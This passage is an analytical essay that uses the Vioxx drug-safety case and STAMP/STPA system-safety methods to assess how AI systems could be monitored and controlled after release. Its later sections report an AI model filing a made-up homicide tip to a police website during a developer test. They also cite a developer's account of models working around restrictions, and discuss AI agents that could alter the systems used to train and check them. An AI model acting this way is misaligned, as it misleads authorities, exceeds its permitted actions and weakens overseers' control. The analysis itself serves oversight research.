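The main new surveillance system is Sentinel, which lets the FDA study side effects using insurance claims held by many organisations. The law required such a system in 2007, but the FDA did not announce full-scale operation until 2016, according to its *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that by April 2024 Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing. Graham's study of Vioxx had used the records of 1.4 million people.

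So far, Sentinel has worked better for checking suspected safety problems than for finding new ones. Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA used it to examine 11 new safety concerns about drugs already on sale. One began with a published report of a baby who developed severe low blood sugar on nadolol, a beta-blocker. Sentinel data on children taking beta-blockers helped the FDA decide to change the drugs' labels. The agency has also begun to search the data for unexpected side effects. Two of these searches produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after a preliminary look.

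Checking suspicions quickly would be valuable in a case like Vioxx, since Graham's study took nearly three years. But insurance claims often lack clinical detail. For example, aspirin bought without a prescription leaves no claim, and aspirin use was central to the dispute over VIGOR.

Sentinel has also helped loosen controls. The FDA had required regular blood tests for patients taking clozapine, a drug for treatment-resistant schizophrenia, because it can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The programme ended in June 2025, after an agency review that drew partly on Sentinel data. In Couturier's prescribing model, better data mainly reduces a drug's use, but in a risk/risk problem it can also show that a precaution is no longer worth its burden.

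FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry on 4 December, lists 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016. These analyses contributed to 12 label changes and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. The FDA was asking for money at that meeting, so it had a reason to present Sentinel favorably. It is also unclear from these numbers how many of the decisions the FDA would have made without Sentinel.

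The record on required studies is less encouraging. The FDA can order a company to study a risk only if it first decides that side-effect reports and Sentinel can't answer the question. Between 2022 and 2024 it relied on Sentinel for 12 drugs, and by the end of that period it had completed or closed the work on four. For most of the others it was still checking whether enough people took the drug. HealthExec's *Government Accountability Office finds flaws in FDA's methods* reported that an earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked reliable and accessible data on post-approval safety issues and studies. Without such data, the agency can't easily track the results of the studies it orders, which makes its power to order them much less useful.

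The FDA has become more dependent on industry money, as Leveson and colleagues feared. Figures in GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (February 2026) imply that industry fees paid for 48 percent of the FDA's work on human drugs in 2008 and 66 percent in 2023. Part of the increase came from new fees on generic and other drugs.

Every five years the FDA negotiates with industry over the fees and what the agency will do in return. In the latest talks, the FDA asked for money to maintain Sentinel but not to improve it. Industry asked for quarterly meetings and more access to Sentinel's data and analyses, according to the FDA minutes of 10 December 2025. It also said that fees should add to public funding rather than replace it. This is closer to the Institute's position than one might expect. A week later the FDA told industry some of its requests were not feasible.

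Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that the FDA and the drug industry reached agreement in principle in January 2026 and that the deal should go to Congress by 15 January 2027. Companies whose drugs Sentinel monitors therefore bargain over its budget, which is broadly consistent with the recall model. But the more serious part of the warning was that the FDA would go easier on drugs as a result, and the minutes contain no sign of this.

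The prediction about workload looked too pessimistic for many years. GAO counted the equivalent of 2,996 full-time staff working on human drugs in 2008 and 7,542 in 2024, although it also found that the FDA had trouble recruiting, training and keeping people. In March 2025 the government announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs across the agency. In a letter to the GAO, the Democratic congressman Pallone (2026) cited reporting that by May the FDA had hired only 350 of the 3,200 reviewers and investigators it sought. He added that the centres responsible for drugs and biological products had continued to lose staff. Bilodeau (2026) reported that the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November.

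Leveson and colleagues were right that the FDA's new duties depended on resources it might not keep. Their detailed model of the agency includes the priorities of Congress and the president. But the 2025 cuts came from a government-wide order to shrink departments, which the analysis did not predict. The staffing figures don't separate the people who monitor approved drugs from other employees.

OSE also remained weak after the law passed. *FDA Yet to Institute Post-Vioxx Recommendations* (2009), an Associated Press story carried by Drug Discovery and Development, reported that the FDA had still not restructured its staff to monitor drug safety better, more than three years after experts recommended it. The GAO urged the agency to plan to transfer more authority from OND to OSE, according to PharmTech's *FDA recommended to continue work on postmarket safety issues*.

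### Was Vioxx a failure of detection or of decisions?

Ralph Edwards, who directed an international drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, thought many reformers had misread the case. In *Better decisions and communication needed rather than regulation* (Edwards, 2005), he argued that Vioxx had exposed "decision making and communication problems, not scientific ones". His group had pioneered data mining of side-effect reports, but he regarded it as just one more tool and objected when people called it the solution. He feared that "hysteria" over Vioxx would lead regulators to replace their methods without checking whether the new ones worked better.

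Much of the evidence supports him. Merck and the FDA had VIGOR's results more than four years before the withdrawal, and better detection would not have stopped Merck from telling its sales representatives to avoid the subject. STAMP is compatible with this view because it also looks for the reasons behind bad decisions. He disagrees with Leveson and colleagues mainly about remedies, since they expected a great deal from better surveillance data.

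But Edwards probably separated science from decisions too sharply. VIGOR's results were ambiguous, and no large placebo-controlled trial resolved the ambiguity until APPROVe. That was a scientific gap, even if it existed because Merck and the FDA had decided not to fill it. In preferring better decisions to regulation, Edwards also overlooked the FDA's lack of legal power in the label dispute. The French drug bulletin Prescrire, by contrast, called the withdrawal the predictable result of major flaws in regulation.

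### A trial inside a drug company

Roche, the Swiss drug company, has tried STPA on a much smaller system than the one Couturier studied. Its staff worked with two specialists from a Zurich university to analyse how the company handles safety signals, which are early indications that a drug may cause harm. They treated the process as a feedback loop in which reports of harm come in, experts judge whether the drug is responsible, and the company changes the label if it is. The system is safe when the label is accurate, so a false warning also counts as a hazard. It can put people off a treatment they need or make doctors stop paying attention to labels.

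*System Theoretic Process Analysis of a Pharmacovigilance Signal Management Process* (Adesina, Hochberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a control structure with 28 controllers and 45 control actions. *Assessing the value of system theoretic process analysis in a pharmacovigilance process* (Adesina, Hussain and colleagues, 2017) reports 215 scenarios in which the process could become unsafe. Existing measures already covered 91 of them, and another 28 related to performance measures that Roche had or was planning. The team set aside 25 as implausible, unimportant, undetectable or outside the study's scope. The remaining 71 led to 26 recommendations.

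Some of the recommendations are quite specific. Roche should review the signals that outsiders found first, to see whether its software requires too much evidence before raising an alert. It should prevent anyone from altering a report between review and final approval. It should also train safety scientists to question their managers' medical judgement. Such training might have helped at the FDA in 2004.

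Adesina and colleagues thought that other methods would probably have missed some of the recommendations, but they don't describe analysing the same process with another method to check. The work took several person-months, so they advise reserving STPA for high-risk processes. They assumed that a second reviewer makes errors of medical judgement less likely, and concentrated on ways that people might bypass the review. In the Vioxx case, however, several groups of experts looked at VIGOR's results and still disagreed about what they meant. The study shows that STPA can produce practical suggestions inside a drug company, but not whether Roche now recognises dangerous side effects sooner.

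## Can the analysis serve as a template for overseeing AI systems after release?

Nobody appears to have published work applying the Vioxx analysis itself to AI. Research that applies STAMP to AI is separate from the proposals for an FDA-style regulator. Combining them would require identifying the AI counterparts of Merck, the FDA and the doctors, then checking whether the resulting model helps explain a real incident.

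### How researchers have applied STAMP to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses Leveson's work to draw seven lessons for people who design or govern AI. It lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves.

Dobbe used these conditions to examine a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification system. Many of the families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. The system influenced decisions about households but did not represent the effects of a false accusation on them. Dobbe argued that including those effects would have led to a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way for families to contest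 them. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent people, but it would not have helped those still wrongly accused to clear their names.

In 2024 risk modellers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used one of Leveson's generic diagrams as a starting point. Later work has focused on loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an argument that an AI system is under adequate control, and found causes of accidents that less structured methods may miss. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues compiled prompts to help analysts look for AI-specific weaknesses in each part of a control loop, and tried them on an example in which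 an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats.

The work closest to Couturier's gap analysis is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They pieced together a generic AI company from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, then asked who was supposed to control the coding agents it uses internally. They found about 50 points where the published structure was incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties had nobody named to carry them out:

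- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a system
- reporting incidents

Couturier had found no such gaps in the drug system. The difference is partly due to the evidence, since Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents and acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties internally. But if those assignments aren't public, outsiders can't hold anyone responsible for carrying them out.

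Carlucci and colleagues also found a named controller who could widen the use of a model before an audit, but none who could narrow it. They questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an AI agent. Half an hour would be a very short delay in drug regulation, where the Vioxx label took 22 months to change, but in STAMP the important measure is how much harm the system can do before the controller responds.

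### From drugs to AI

Separately, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute have each examined the idea of using the FDA as a model for AI oversight. Carpenter and Ezell focused on approval, which requires a company to test its product to a set standard before the government lets the company sell it. They thought approval would suit advanced AI poorly if governments copied it too simply, partly because the product is hard to define.

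The Vioxx case is most useful for thinking about post-deployment oversight, meaning the monitoring and correction of an AI system after its release, because most of the failures came after the FDA approved the drug. The table below adapts Couturier's control structure to this kind of oversight. The mapping is an illustration and does not appear in any of the works above.

| Controller | Drug counterpart | Control action | Feedback | Likely weakness |
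|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Merck | Restrict, retrain or withdraw the model | Usage records, tests, complaints | Earns money from the model it has to police |
| Regulator or state institute | FDA | Investigate, fine or restrict; an institute may only be able to test and advise | Incident reports, its own tests | Relies on developers for evidence |
| Deploying organisation or professional user | Doctors and health plans | Choose the model, limit its permissions, check its work | Errors in its own work | Sees too few cases to notice a pattern |
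| Outside evaluators and publication channels | Researchers and journals | Publish findings and correct false claims | Model access and data | Developers decide what they can see |
| End users | Patients | Stop using the model, complain | Their own experience | May not recognise a harm or know where to report it |

A regulator's powers over AI depend heavily on the jurisdiction. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act without a developer's agreement, whereas the FDA needed Merck's agreement to change the Vioxx label.

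California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Merck, by contrast, had to report every adverse event it learned of, however minor. A narrow duty spares regulators many trivial reports, but they may never hear about the small incidents that come before a large one.

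### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that Anthropic had released the previous year, sent a Philadelphia police website a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip claimed that the writer remembered seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page had no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

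This is an imperfect example of post-deployment oversight because it was the developer's own test of a released model, not a customer's use. But the model acted on a real website run for real investigators, and the dates are unusually clear.

Anthropic was responsible for the task, the instructions and the monitoring. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". In STAMP's terms, Claude took an unsafe control action by submitting the tip, and Anthropic omitted a rule against form submissions.

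STPA starts from the hazard, which here is that false information reaches a public authority. It therefore suggests a constraint against that outcome, which would also cover emails and online chats, rather than just adding forms to the list of forbidden actions. A model might still misapply such a broad rule, so it would be sensible to block form submissions during tests as well.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't fit the police tip very well, since no instruction barred Claude from using the form. The company said in its published account that it was changing its training to make misbehaviour less likely. Training a model to respect restrictions would help in many of the other cases, but it may do little where no relevant restriction exists.

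The police knew nothing about the tip for 81 days. According to ABC News, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified them on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though it was closer to three months. Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline could have saved nine days at most. With Vioxx, by contrast, most of the delay came after the VIGOR results were in.

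One control, the website's spam filter, did work and kept the tip from reaching homicide detectives. But officials did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so it is hard to know whether the filter would stop a more convincing one. The filter also removed a possible source of feedback. A detective who followed up on the tip might have discovered in July that something was wrong, though this would have wasted time and perhaps given a family false hope. The police found the message in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

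No regulator seems to have helped find the problem. The tip caused no injury, so SB 53 probably did not require a report, and Anthropic's nine days would have met the 15-day limit anyway. A report under that law would have gone to the state of California, not the Philadelphia police. Anthropic writes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. It judged that the incidents it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". The police account supports this for the false tip, but for most of the other cases the public has only Anthropic's word, because the company withheld the names of the organisations. Its stated reasons are reasonable, since some organisations had asked not to be named and naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems.

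Merck told its sales staff not to discuss VIGOR. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident that it could perhaps have kept quiet. But in both cases the company decided what outsiders would learn and when. Anthropic says it wants to publish standalone accounts of model behaviour more often, alongside the documents it issues with each model and its risk reports every three to six months. These are useful, but none gives outsiders an independent view of what the company has missed.

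Anthropic also took the much stronger step of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. This protects the public, but it creates a tradeoff similar to the risk/risk problem with drugs. Anthropic may learn less from tests without the live internet about how a model will behave on real websites, where many customers will use it.

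The table also has no row for the Philadelphia police, who had not bought Claude, deployed it or asked it for anything. The people Vioxx harmed knew they were taking a drug, but an AI agent can affect people who don't know it exists. The template therefore needs a sixth row for bystanders, who need a way to find out which company is behind an automated message and to complain to it. A label on the tip naming the test and its operator would have been a simple first step.

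### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The general reply to objections is that STAMP requires control loops, and a regulator like the FDA is only one way to provide them. Dobbe's four conditions are a good test of that reply because each difference between drugs and AI makes at least one of the conditions harder to meet.

Drugs have approved uses and standard doses, and a trial can compare patients who take one with patients who don't. A general-purpose AI model has no list of approved uses, and probably no one would have thought to test whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would file police tips. There is also no obvious equivalent of a patient-year, and without knowing how many pages the model visited, outsiders can't tell how often it acts like this.

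When a harm is conspicuous, STAMP can be used without knowing how often it occurs. One false tip is enough to show that a constraint was missing. STAMP helps much less with a small increase in a harm that is already common, such as bad medical advice or faulty code. Heart attacks on Vioxx were this kind of harm, and only a placebo-controlled trial settled the dispute. Developers could make similar comparisons by giving the same tasks to an older model or to people. Without such comparisons, the controllers in even a perfectly drawn control structure won't know whether anything is wrong.

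Drugs and AI models also differ in how easily they can be withdrawn, though drugs aren't always easier. Merck took Vioxx off the market within days of contacting the FDA about APPROVe, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within a day. Faster withdrawal wouldn't have helped with Vioxx, because the slow part was deciding to withdraw it.

When developers replace models quickly, evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A developer might replace its model several times in the time Graham's Kaiser study took, so monitoring would have to produce answers in weeks to be much use.

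Models whose weights are public are much harder to control. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can keep running it whatever the developer or a regulator decides. The European Commission can restrict sales, but it can't delete every copy. In Dobbe's terms, the developer has lost its means of affecting the system. An analyst can use STAMP to identify the loss of the original control loop, but not to restore it. The analyst can respond by moving controls to the period before release, or to the companies that host and deploy the model.

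The lack of prior approval is a weaker objection. Most AI models can go on sale without a regulator's permission, so the authorities may start with less evidence than the FDA had about Vioxx. But approval didn't prevent the Vioxx disaster, and a regulator can monitor a product it never approved. It does need the power to act on what it finds. The Commission now has that power on paper. At the federal level in the United States, ABC News reported that AI companies signed an agreement in September 2026 to police themselves and that President Trump called it "morally binding". A regulator with nothing stronger than such an agreement would have to rely on persuasion, as OSE did at the FDA.

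The hardest difference to deal with is that AI systems can affect their own oversight. A pill can't change the results of its clinical trial, but the coding agents that Carlucci and colleagues considered may be able to alter a company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems used to train and evaluate the agents. Reviewers who check each change separately may also miss a gradual weakening of the safeguards.

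STAMP can represent some of the influence that a controlled party has over its controller. Merck, for example, was supposed to be under the FDA's control but still managed to weaken Vioxx's label. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both a controller and controlled. But they did not fully address systems that modify their own training, groups of AI agents, or structures with no single controller. They also set aside whether an AI's aims match human ones, and left open whether their framework would work for AI with human-level or greater abilities.

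A control loop is of little use if the system it controls can tamper with the feedback. With Vioxx, the Kaiser records were valuable partly because Merck didn't produce them. The nearest equivalents for AI would be activity logs that the model can't alter, tests by people who don't work for the developer, and complaints from bystanders such as the Philadelphia police.
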